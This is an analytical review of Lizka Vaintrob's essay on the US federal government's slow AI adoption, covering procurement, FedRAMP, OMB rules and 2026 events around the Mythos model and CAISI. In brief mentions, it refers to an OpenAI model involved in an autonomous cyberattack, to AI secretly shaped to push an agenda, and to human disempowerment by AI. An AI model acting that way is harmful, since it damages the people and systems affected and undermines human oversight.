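# Lizka Vaintrob's "The AI Adoption Gap" and the case for helping the US government adopt AI

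## The essay and the federal AI adoption gap it describes

*The AI Adoption Gap* is an essay by Lizka Vaintrob about how slowly the United States government is adopting artificial intelligence, and why that might be dangerous. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, published it on 1 April 2025. Vaintrob focuses on the government's own use of AI, while most writing on AI and government is about regulation. Vaintrob thinks the two are connected, because a government that cannot use AI well may be unable to govern it.

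Vaintrob, who had earlier worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was studying which applications of AI the world would do well to get first. She told a critical reader after publication that she kept returning to a different worry, that some groups whose decisions matter a great deal would be left behind in using AI at all. Governments seemed to be one of them. After a "mini deep dive", she expected that the federal government would fall under the sway of whichever part of it used AI best, become irrelevant, or adopt AI late and chaotically. She did not expect policymakers to read the essay, but hoped that think-tank researchers with more experience of government would take up whatever was correct in it. She was "not very satisfied" with the piece, partly because she had never settled whom it was for. This shows in the text, which is a broad sketch with most of its evidence in the footnotes.

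"The AI Adoption Gap" argues that the US federal government is behind the private sector in using AI, will probably fall further behind, and that the harm would go beyond lost efficiency. Advanced AI may bring existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the government would face them with too little state capacity, the ability to carry out its decisions. Democratic institutions would become weaker relative to companies and other groups that use AI well. Delay would also make the government more likely to adopt AI in a sudden rush, usually after a crisis, with little time for testing. Vaintrob grants that adoption has its own dangers, including that government demand could make very powerful AI arrive sooner. She concludes that careful help with adoption is a neglected way to reduce existential risk, and that people outside government should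 also prepare in case such help fails.

By AI, Vaintrob mainly means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. Adoption ranges from shallow uses, such as an employee drafting a memo with an assistant, to deep ones, such as an agency automating a whole process or changing how it reaches decisions. Her examples of deep use include automated compliance monitoring by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and rapid testing of new AI systems by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The adoption gap is the difference between how far the private sector and the federal government have adopted AI. Almost all the available numbers measure either shallow use or something else that may not go along with it.

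### The evidence in 2025

Vaintrob writes that AI work makes up four times as large a share of job listings in the private sector as in the public sector, but the figures in her own footnote, 2% and 0.25%, make it eight times. The footnote matches its source, *AI in the US Public Sector vs. Private Sector*, in which Makridis and Alterovitz analysed postings from 2017 to 2023 in the database of Lightcast, a labour-market data firm. They found that AI jobs grew from 0.5% to roughly 2% of private postings and stayed at about 0.25% of public ones. The "four times" may be the growth of the private share. The mistake understates her case, but postings only measure demand for specialists, and everyone in an office with no AI engineers could still be using a chatbot.

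Her survey evidence is weaker. In late 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, worked with the research firm Market Connections to survey 839 IT decision-makers. Only 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI, and about 30% expected it to do so within two years. Vaintrob compares this with surveys of individuals, in which over 28% of American adults used generative AI for work and 52% of knowledge workers used AI weekly. But an organisation can truthfully report that it hasn't adopted generative AI even if many of its staff use ChatGPT for work. The sample also included education, healthcare and nonprofits, as Route Fifty's *Trust and security are top concerns in the public sector’s use* (2024) reported, so the results don't describe the federal government specifically. And 85% of respondents said they needed a partner or vendor to help them, a finding in which AWS, as a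 vendor, had a commercial interest. Vaintrob acknowledges that comparisons across surveys are difficult, and cites another late-2024 survey, from the Hoover Institution, as further support.

The contract figures are firmer, but they don't measure how far federal agencies were behind business. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found in a 2024 study that agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts by August 2023, up from $261 million a year earlier. If agencies used those contracts to the full, they would be worth $4.56 billion. TIME reported that defence accounted for $557 million of the committed money, or about 82%. That left $118 million for every other agency combined, some of it spread over several years. Vaintrob adds that defence has historically accounted for only 40% to 50% of federal IT spending, so the imbalance is specific to AI. Civilian agencies were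 therefore far behind the military, though the figures stop early in the life of today's language models. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* extends the series to March 2026 and finds more contracts and a shift toward larger firms.

I would not want to rest much on any one of these numbers.

The evidence all points in the same direction, and little better was available in early 2025, though a careful statistician might rightly object to it.

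### Where adoption stands now

The main public record of federal AI use is the use case inventory, the list of AI applications that civilian agencies must report each year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' use and purchase of AI, issues the reporting guidance. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, as the number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41. Large agencies reported 76% of the 2025 total, an average of 211 each, while the eleven small agencies reported 60 combined. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were still pilots or earlier. About 12% of uses were high-impact, OMB's 2025 category for AI whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision, and many of those lacked required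 information on safeguards.

Some of the fivefold growth in reported AI use cases over two years is real, but Brookings attributes part of it to clearer reporting instructions, and the counts have worse problems. Agencies report on themselves. The Defense Department, the heaviest spender, is exempt, as are some intelligence agencies. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI use cases, while others did not, and some entered the same tool several times for different offices. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool for predicting reoffending, but only one labeled it high-impact.

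Even a perfect federal inventory would not measure the gap, because it would count a chatbot for fifty thousand people the same as a script for three people. More basically, companies file no such inventory, so there is no company figure to compare with the federal one.

Surveys of employees do cover both sides. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup's results for the last quarter of 2025, and they are awkward for the essay. Among public-sector employees 43% used AI at work at least a few times a year, against 41% in the private sector. The private lead survives only among frequent users, those who use it at least a few times a week: 25% against 21%. (Makridis also co-wrote the job-postings study, so the same researcher has supplied evidence for a wide gap and for a narrow one.)

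The near-tie somewhat understates the gap between government and the private sector, because the public sector has more desk jobs and desk workers use AI more: 40% of finance employees were frequent users, against 19% in retail. Among employees whose organisations have adopted AI and whose managers support it, 80% in the private sector were frequent users, against 65% in the public sector. The public figures also include state workers, so they don't measure federal use alone. Even so, the claim that public employees use AI less than other Americans no longer looks safe to repeat without qualification. At the federal Office of Personnel Management, over 70% of staff use at least one language model, according to its chief information officer, quoted in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). The remaining gap is in frequent use and, more importantly, in deep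 adoption, for which nobody has good comparative data. One hint is that 53% of private employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 37% of public employees.

### How an AI product reaches an agency desk

Vaintrob attributes slow adoption to scarce talent, convoluted purchasing, old IT systems, disorganised data, legal burdens and poor incentives. Few of these problems are specific to AI. They are easier to understand in sequence, through the example of a start-up that sells an AI coding assistant and an agency whose programmers want it.

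The first obstacle is funding, because federal budgeting begins about a year and a half before the fiscal year does, according to Brookings. An agency that wanted the assistant in October 2026 had to start planning for it around April 2025, the month the essay came out, and guess what such a tool would do and cost. Agencies can avoid this by applying to a pooled fund for technology projects, but they must write detailed multiyear plans and generally repay the award.

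Procurement, the rules and steps by which agencies buy goods and services, comes next. An agency typically lists its requirements, publishes a solicitation, compares the offers and awards a contract. This works better for office furniture than for software whose abilities may change between the solicitation and the award. The agency can skip much of the process if the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and shared purchasing for the government, has already negotiated a common deal. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models through such a deal for $1 for a year. Price was not the obstacle, but FedScoop pointed out that no major AI provider then had authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

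FedRAMP is the federal programme that approves cloud services as secure enough for agencies to use. Traditionally, a vendor needed an agency to sponsor its application, often had to offer a separate government version, and had to assemble one large package of security evidence at the start. A start-up with plenty of private customers may reasonably decide not to apply. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, called the time-consuming and expensive authorisation process one of the biggest hurdles to federal AI adoption in *AI in action* (2025). OpenAI was already seeking approval for ChatGPT Enterprise when Vaintrob was writing, but did not announce it until 27 April 2026, over a year later (OpenAI, 2026). The approval came through a new, faster track called FedRAMP 20x. In the meantime, agencies could run ChatGPT Gov inside Microsoft cloud systems they already had, so the delay did not completely prevent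 them from using ChatGPT.

Even after a product has FedRAMP approval, an agency must still grant an authority to operate, its formal permission to run a particular system, following a security assessment. The assessment covers the system as it is at one moment, and a major change usually triggers another. This process is poorly suited to a vendor that replaces the underlying model several times a year.

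The assistant also needs data it can use, and government data is often sensitive, scattered across incompatible systems, or still on paper. Vaintrob cites Wired's reporting on a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted for navigating GSA's main portal. Someone would have to map every database and describe its columns by hand, which would realistically take years, though it might look like a quick project to an outsider.

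Last, people have to learn to use the product. Makridis notes that many employees with access to AI don't use it because they do not see how it applies to their work. The stages overlap, so the total delay is not the sum of their lengths, but a problem at any stage can stop a product.

Vaintrob's concrete example of a security requirement slowing adoption is Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in AI assistant. GSA's technology team reportedly approved Cursor for internal use in early 2025, then reversed the decision and opened a review because Cursor's developer had no near-term plans to seek FedRAMP authorisation. GSA turned instead to GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant owned by Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly seeking to develop ‘GSAi’ government chatbot* (2025), which relays Wired's reporting.

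It is a good example of something slightly different, because GSA's programmers were still going to have AI, just not their first choice, and the business went to a company that already dominates the government's office software. The requirement may also have been right, since a code editor has access to a lot that an agency would rather keep private. Cursor's developer has since changed its mind about the federal market. Its job advert *GRC Security Engineer, Federal & Public Sector* describes FedRAMP as a key path and seeks someone to lead the technical work. The developer also has a much richer parent now that SpaceX has bought it (Channel Insider, *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*).

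A shortage of talent and poor incentives also hold back adoption at every stage. Agencies need people who can write sensible requirements, judge the security evidence, sort out the data and notice when the product does not work, but posted salaries for AI jobs are roughly 50% higher in the private sector. An official who tries a new tool and leaks personal records can expect an investigation, while one who saves the agency money with the same tool can expect little reward. Technologists who had scaled up pilot projects told Brookings that it mattered to have a supervisor who gave them explicit room to experiment. Gallup found that in public organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees use it frequently where managers support it, compared with 37% where they do not. By tying AI to job cuts, DOGE probably made employees more reluctant to test tools that could replace them.

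### Will the gap widen?

Vaintrob expects the gap between government and private companies to widen. The causes of the government's delay will mostly persist, while companies that stand still will be overtaken by competitors. Companies that use AI well also gain money and expertise, which make further adoption easier. More advanced systems may be especially hard to fit into government settings. Vaintrob also points out that if AI capabilities grow faster than linearly, a fixed lag in time becomes a growing gap in capability.

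In a made-up example, frontier capability doubles every year, reaching 2^t after t years, and the government always uses what the frontier offered two years earlier, 2^(t−2).

| Year | Frontier | Government | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 |

The difference grows without limit, as Vaintrob says, but the ratio stays at four. If progress were linear, the difference would be constant and the ratio would shrink toward one. Part of the problem is that none of these units measures anything real. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve becomes a straight line and the growing gap becomes constant.

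Much of Vaintrob's argument concerns something like a contest, in which the government must test a model that a company built, defend networks against attackers who use AI, or oversee firms that can outpace it. The ratio seems the better measure for these cases, and a fixed lag alone does not worsen it. The difference matters more where work piles up. If AI systems take more consequential actions each year and regulators can check a constant share of them, the number left unchecked still grows. The fixed-lag point therefore supports her argument about backlogs but is not enough to support her argument about contests.

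A stronger version of the argument would consider the speed of AI progress. If capability doubles every d years and the government lags by L years, the newest AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the AI the government uses. With a two-year lag, this ratio rises from four to sixteen if the doubling time falls from a year to six months, and agencies would have to halve their lag to bring it back to four. On this view, the gap widens if AI progress speeds up by a larger factor than the government cuts its lag.

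Delays in getting access to AI tools have clearly shrunk. Fifteen months after FedScoop found no major AI provider with FedRAMP authorisation, Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, listed pilot certifications for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, a full certification for the AI search company Perplexity, and nearly 100 products in the queue. But most reported AI uses with a known status have not reached deployment, and Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale. The gap in access has probably narrowed since the essay appeared, while the gap in deep adoption probably has not, though the latter is a guess.

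Vaintrob gives three conditions under which the gap might not widen. The first is a major plateau in AI progress, which would let laggards catch up. In the example above, the government would catch up two years after the frontier stopped moving. There has been no such plateau. The second is that the government might take more direct control of AI development, which could give it the best systems, though perhaps only a few officials would have access to them. The third is that adoption might become a top national priority. On paper, it has. Three administrations in a row have made it a priority, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes instructions for agencies to speed up. But even an agency that acted on the plan the day it came out would have been about fourteen months from the start of the first fiscal year whose budget it had a real chance to shape.

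## Why the essay holds that slow and rushed adoption are both dangerous

An agency that is years behind on office software wastes money, but few people would call that an existential risk. Vaintrob therefore has to explain how slow adoption could lead to catastrophe. *The AI Adoption Gap* gives three separate arguments, and a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### The case for moving now

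Vaintrob's main argument is that advanced AI will bring problems that are technically complex and arrive fast, and that ordinary government competence may not be enough to handle them. Officials may have to verify that a new model is safe, audit a company without exposing private data, defend networks against attack, and supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. They will need AI tools to keep up, and because agencies adopt new tools slowly, they have to start before the danger appears. Vaintrob compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which she thinks happened partly because finance became more complex while regulators did not get better at monitoring it. The catastrophes she worries about now are pandemics, war between great powers, the breakdown of social and economic institutions, and "human disempowerment by advanced AI".

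The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that someone needs these tools to the claim that the agencies themselves need them. One reader pointed out that federal contractors adopt new technology faster than agencies do. Vaintrob replied that relying on contractors was maybe the default way for things to go fine, but she worried about a world in which they held almost all of the government's AI capacity.

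Vaintrob also argues that AI could upset the balance of power. Groups that use AI well will make large profits, which they can turn into political influence, partly through AI-assisted lobbying. Those that also supply the government's AI can use that position to escape oversight, as Microsoft may already do with its software. Democratic bodies that do not gain AI capacity at a similar rate will lose relative influence, even if nobody attacks them. Power can also shift within the government without anyone planning it, because an office that automates early can handle more work and so takes on more responsibility. The shift can also be deliberate, if officials come to rely on an AI system that someone has secretly shaped to advance an agenda.

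Vaintrob also argues that pressure to automate will keep growing as AI improves. An agency that has moved slowly will have little expertise and few tested safeguards when a crisis makes further delay politically impossible, so it will cut corners. Vaintrob expects a late rush to be worse than an early one, because AI systems will be more capable and act more on their own, fewer companies will sell them, and the world may be more volatile. An agency that starts early can test and correct its systems as it goes, and can use the time they save to manage the next ones.

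### The risks she concedes

Vaintrob lists three risks of adoption itself. First, people who control the government's AI systems could use them to subvert democratic decisions or access sensitive data, and dependence on AI companies could weaken the government's oversight of them. Second, agencies could deploy AI unsafely, for example in military processes that escalate a conflict or in systems that interact in ways nobody predicted. Third, adoption could contribute to an AI race. Other countries may see it as a threat and automate faster, and government spending may bring more powerful AI sooner.

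As a result, she argues, the government faces a "dual imperative" to adopt AI both quickly and safely, and failing at either could be catastrophic. She does not recommend a medium speed. No single decision sets the pace of adoption across the federal government, so a general stance for speed or for caution would mostly lead to bad decisions about particular measures. Agencies might drop an important test to save a week, for example, or block a harmless translation tool out of caution. Vaintrob told one reader that some of the White House's 2024 guidance on AI had looked good to her before she studied the subject and harmful afterwards.

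Michael Dickens, a writer who thinks the priority should be getting any AI safety regulation at all, found this confusing because most of the essay up to that point argues for speed, and then Vaintrob calls speed the wrong question. He also thought the essay listed downsides without discussing tradeoffs. Vaintrob conceded that she had not handled this well. She had led with the benefits because readers worried about existential risk already think mostly about the dangers of AI products.

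That explains the emphasis, but the essay still doesn't weigh the two dangers against each other, and this omission matters most for Vaintrob's argument about power. In that argument, she treats buying AI from a handful of companies as part of the solution, but she also includes it in her list of risks. Whether it helps or harms depends on whether an agency has people who can judge a product and replace it. Her argument about power therefore mainly supports building expertise, and only secondarily supports adoption.

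### Is competence the bottleneck?

Dickens's main objection was to the argument from state capacity. He argued that the United States lacks good AI rules because politicians are unwilling to pass them, and that better tools would not change that. He cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which he thought was competent enough but which the governor vetoed in 2024. He argued that AI companies will dislike any rule that restricts them, however well drafted, and that giving officials AI might even make them less willing to regulate it, because they would become attached to their systems. He also did not think the government's internal use of AI would matter once AI is powerful enough to threaten human existence.

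Vaintrob answers that good regulation takes both willingness and competence. She argues that the government is not on track to be competent, and that nobody should be confident about how willing it will be. Much AI governance work assumes that the government can require tests and notice when a company skips them. She also expects a period before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when the government can do useful things and AI tools can help it do them.

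Another participant suggested that a more competent government would make people more willing to regulate AI, since many Americans oppose regulation because they expect the government to botch it. Someone else replied that this was probably true but an extremely roundabout way to make a difference. That seems right, because reforming a whole government and then waiting for the public to notice would take far longer than most people in this debate think they have.

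Much of the disagreement between Dickens and Vaintrob arises because they have different stages of regulation in mind. Dickens's point is strongest while there are no rules to enforce, and Vaintrob's begins to matter only once a government decides to act. SB 1047 is evidence that legislators can write a decent bill, but it doesn't show whether an agency could enforce one.

Dickens also complained that the essay hardly mentions extinction. "Human disempowerment" comes last in its list of catastrophes, and he took the phrase for a euphemism in a report written to sound respectable. Vaintrob denied hiding anything. She expected nearly all her readers to have thought about AI killing everyone, and she is very worried about it herself, but she thinks a loss of human control might not look like that at first. She had moved the item down the list to open with something narrower. The order of the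 list matters less than the disagreement behind it. Someone who expects one sudden and decisive loss of control will see little use in better-equipped agencies, but Vaintrob also fears pandemics and wars, so she sees much more use in them.

### What happened when the government did act

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington. The Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry officials then fought over how to respond, and Trump scrapped one executive order at the last minute, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. He signed another, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It set up a voluntary review in which companies submit unreleased frontier models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. National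 security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) took this to mean there would be no "FDA for AI".

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The government said it was targeting foreign use, but the whole public lost access, and the models were unavailable until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it had to wait until July for approval of a broad launch.

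Conner (2026) called this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the argument at more length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The administration had still not published its framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that has just watched Anthropic lose its best models is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

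The government's willingness to restrict AI can therefore change within weeks. An administration that had opposed licensing was deciding model by model what the public could use. Dickens can fairly reply that a scare and a power struggle caused this change, not an agency's adoption of a chatbot. The administration was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which makes it harder to read the withdrawal as a considered view about safety. But the episode counts against his claim that government capability will not matter once AI is dangerous. Mythos was dangerous enough for the government to intervene, and a capable government could still have done much that was useful.

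The job of judging the models belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside NIST, which the administration renamed in autumn 2026 to include "Super Intelligence" in its title. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but the results apparently had little influence. The White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders struggled over the decision, and no law requires them or the companies to listen to CAISI.

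The centre is also small. Congress gave it $10 million out of NIST's $1.85 billion, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a think tank, counts about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year by including half of a two-year loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and over three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The American centre's headcount is less certain. Machine Herald (2026), a site with AI-written articles, gives about 30 staff and credits the figure to Federal News Network.

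This difference may explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on these models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June, and it may have found problems that outsiders cannot see. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues more broadly that without a shared understanding of risk, the government cannot tell a new danger from an old vulnerability in a more powerful model.

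All this supports Vaintrob's argument about competence more than her argument about adoption. CAISI was short of money, staff and authority. AI tools could help a team of that size test more models, and rapid testing at NIST is one of the essay's examples of deep adoption. But faster tests would not have helped much in June, because the people making the decision could ignore the results.

The administration has since moved the centre's expertise closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three senior officials to report to two White House offices. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News found that some critics fear the centre's findings will be politicised, while others hope it will gain prominence and perhaps more funding.

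This looks like a small example of what Vaintrob warned about, that one part of the government might gain capacity before the rest. It also shows a gap in her argument about power. She mostly treats federal agencies as if they stood for democracy, but Congress and the courts do not automatically gain when the executive branch gets better at AI. Conner imagines a White House that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuses it to the Democrats. Dickens had argued more generally that governments often act against their own people, so making them more effective can also do harm. Vaintrob agreed and said she had left the problem out of scope, but she thinks the alternative, with almost no governance of AI, is worse.

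### Would a late rush be worse?

Dickens also noted that the essay gives no evidence for its claim that gradual adoption is much safer than a rapid scale-up. Vaintrob replied that this was one of the points she was more confident about, but did not argue it further. The claim rests on reasoning alone, and there is a reasonable case against it, because a late adopter can buy products that businesses have already tested for years. Delay becomes dangerous if a crisis pushes agencies straight to the newest systems and if earlier practice would have prepared them, but five years of drafting memos with a chatbot may not prepare staff to supervise an automated benefits office.

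Dickens was also puzzled by the idea that a "conspicuous failure" would set off a rush, since he saw no reason for an agency to hurry to buy something that had just failed. Vaintrob explained that she meant failures of government, not of AI. For example, a foreign power might hack federal systems, perhaps with AI, and an embarrassed administration might demand fast modernisation. The White House might lose patience after a flashy project stalls, or it might turn out after a terrorist attack that an agency had been acting too slowly.

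The first of these has a rough parallel in 2026. Besides the review of new models, the June order directs agencies to expand their use of AI-enabled defensive tools, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A scare about what AI could do to computer networks led within two months to an instruction to use more AI. That answers Dickens's puzzle, though the order only instructs agencies to expand their use of these tools, and they may do so carefully.

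Agencies also appear to be deploying AI faster than they are putting safeguards in place. OMB requires them to report on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information. The high-impact category has also become narrower. The Biden administration's rules covered any AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, even if it was not the principal basis. Between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. One of the downgraded uses helps FBI field offices sort threats.

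The missing entries look more like poor compliance than rushed adoption. An agency may have run a test and not reported it. At least 175 of the 445 high-impact uses had already appeared in the previous year's inventory under the older label, so many were not new. Vaintrob does predict something similar, arguing that agencies without the capacity to comply will drop burdensome safeguards. But on her account the problem should be worst in a crisis, and these gaps appeared in an ordinary year.

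An example from the Agriculture Department comes closer to what she fears. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead there, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop to check the AI's work was "untenable" because the resources were gone. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas also said AI agents should have minimal privileges and should run unattended only where an agency has strong risk management, a well-analysed network and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for human review at the same event. Rojas was one official describing a direction, so his remarks are not evidence of an unsafe deployment. But they do suggest that staff cuts could lead to hasty automation even without a crisis, by removing the people who would have checked the AI's work. The essay barely covers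 this possibility.

DOGE is the clearest case of haste. Its AI projects do not appear in the use case inventories. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE software engineer with no experience in government or health care had quickly built an AI tool to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said that its employees reviewed contracts before cancelling them.

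This was rushed adoption, and a few weeks of testing would probably have caught the errors. It was triggered by a new administration's enthusiasm, which Vaintrob lists along with conspicuous failures as a possible cause of rushed adoption. But we can't tell from one bad tool whether gradual adoption is safer. That would require comparing it with agencies that automated similar work slowly, which Vaintrob does not do.

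## Recommendations on procurement, staff and contingency plans, and the careers they imply

Vaintrob would judge each measure on whether it helps agencies adopt AI and whether it makes their use of AI safer, rather than favor speed or caution in general. *The AI Adoption Gap* shows the possible results in a four-quadrant diagram. She would start with the "win-wins", which do both. She would accept a measure that helps one goal and hurts the other when the gain clearly outweighs the harm.

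A policy meant as a safeguard may not make AI use safer. Vaintrob cites a paper on policies that require humans to oversee government algorithms. It found that staff often could not provide the oversight, so the policies made faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. She wants safeguards that are easy to apply, keep working as AI improves and survive a crisis.

### One approval for many agencies

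One of her "win-wins" is to let an agency rely on a security approval another agency has already given. Suppose the Labor Department spends six months assessing an AI product that summarises documents, and the Commerce Department then wants it too. Commerce would normally need its own assessment before granting an authority to operate. With reuse, it would accept Labor's findings and check only what differs, such as which Commerce databases the product can reach.

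Commerce saves most of six months. The vendor doesn't have to answer the same questions twice, which matters most to a start-up. Small agencies probably gain even more, since some may have nobody who could do the assessment. In support, Vaintrob cites Google, which has asked the government for this kind of reuse and would benefit from it as a seller.

Reusing one agency's assessment adds the risk that its mistake spreads to the others. Suppose a product has a serious flaw that any single assessment would find 80% of the time. If ten agencies assess it independently, two of them will miss the flaw on average. If one agency assesses it for all ten, there is a 20% chance that all ten are exposed, which is also two on average. But ten agencies failing together is far worse than two failing separately, especially for someone worried about catastrophes. With ten assessments, at least one agency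 will also almost certainly find the flaw and can warn the others. Reuse does better if the agencies put some of the effort they save into the shared assessment. If that raises its chance of finding the flaw to 95%, the average number of agencies exposed falls to 0.5.

Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, describe a shared approval that went badly. Reviewers for FedRAMP could not vouch for a large Microsoft cloud product, because Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. FedRAMP approved it anyway, and agencies that relied on the approval may not have known about the reviewers' doubts. So reuse looks like a win-win for a tool that summarises public documents, but a second agency should still do some of its own testing on a tool that handles tax records.

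### Buying AI since April 2025

Two days after the essay came out, too soon for it to have influenced them, OMB issued two memos that did some of what it recommends. In the purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), Vought (2025) told agencies to try products in realistic conditions before buying, to seek out companies new to government work, and to avoid contracts that make it costly to switch vendors. Contracts should also bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. GSA was to build an internal library where agencies could share contract language and negotiated prices. The rules apply to solicitations from the end of September 2025, but not to national security systems.

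Most of these recommendations do well on both criteria, at least in theory, but an agency still needs someone who can tell whether a demonstration went well.

Security approval has changed more visibly. FedRAMP 20x no longer requires an agency sponsor or a separate government version of the product. Bennet (2026) reported in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that FedRAMP finalised the rules in June 2026. According to Will, Perplexity received the first full certification at the level closest to the old "moderate" one in November. The effect on access is large. On 4 August, only weeks after the broad release of the GPT-5.6 models, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use them.

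That is an excellent result for adoption. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the quick review catches as much as the slow one did, and the Microsoft case suggests that the slow one wasn't very rigorous. Kelley also notes that one of the new OpenAI models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack a few weeks before agencies got access. Security approval for a cloud service mostly concerns data protection, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a judgement on how the model behaves.

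According to Brookings, GSA's OneGov agreements, such as the $1 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, especially help smaller agencies. The agreements have little effect on safety either way, apart from the question of what happens when a low introductory price ends after an agency has come to depend on the product.

Vaintrob also asked for standard terms in AI contracts. GSA issued some in late September 2026, after two rounds of public comment. They are mandatory from 19 October, while GSA continues to work on a formal rule. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, found that critics of earlier drafts were mostly relieved. The clause now defines more clearly which information about the government's use of a product is protected. GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a 2025 executive order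 that one procurement scholar called technically and contractually unworkable.

Some of it survives. Contractors must still provide documentation tied to those principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director said she could not define. Vendors can't easily design a product for a test this vague, so this part probably hurts adoption without making anything safer. The data terms are much better. They protect agencies and save each one from drafting its own, though an industry group warned that several parts of the clause could still deter companies.

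The record on flexible funding is worse. Vaintrob wanted to expand the Technology Modernization Fund, the government's pooled fund for technology projects. Congress instead let its authorisation lapse for two months before renewing it. The fund has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, with $51 million going to AI-related ones. One award gave $10 million to NIST's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, which is as much as Congress now gives the centre in a year. Even a two-month lapse makes it harder for agencies to rely on the fund when planning several years of work.

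### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

Vaintrob recommends drawing a clear line between low-risk and high-risk uses, and gives "rights-impacting" as an example of a vague category to avoid. OMB's other April 2025 memo, M-25-21, replaced that label and "safety-impacting" with a single "high-impact" category. It kept most of the surrounding structure, as Brookings explains in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

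OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) also requires agencies to train the people who operate high-impact systems and to stop using any that lack the required safeguards. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, so the gaps in the 2025 inventories predate the deadline.

In practice, the new category mostly covers the same uses as before. Brookings could match a little over 200 previously flagged uses across the two years' inventories, and about 85% of them kept the stricter label. Eight other uses gained it for the first time. For more than half of the 32 downgrades, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

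One label is easier to apply than two, but it's still unclear which uses it covers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated uses as not high-impact when the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled similar uses high-impact while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis for action. Vaintrob criticized the term "rights-impacting" as vague, and that criticism applies almost as well to "principal basis".

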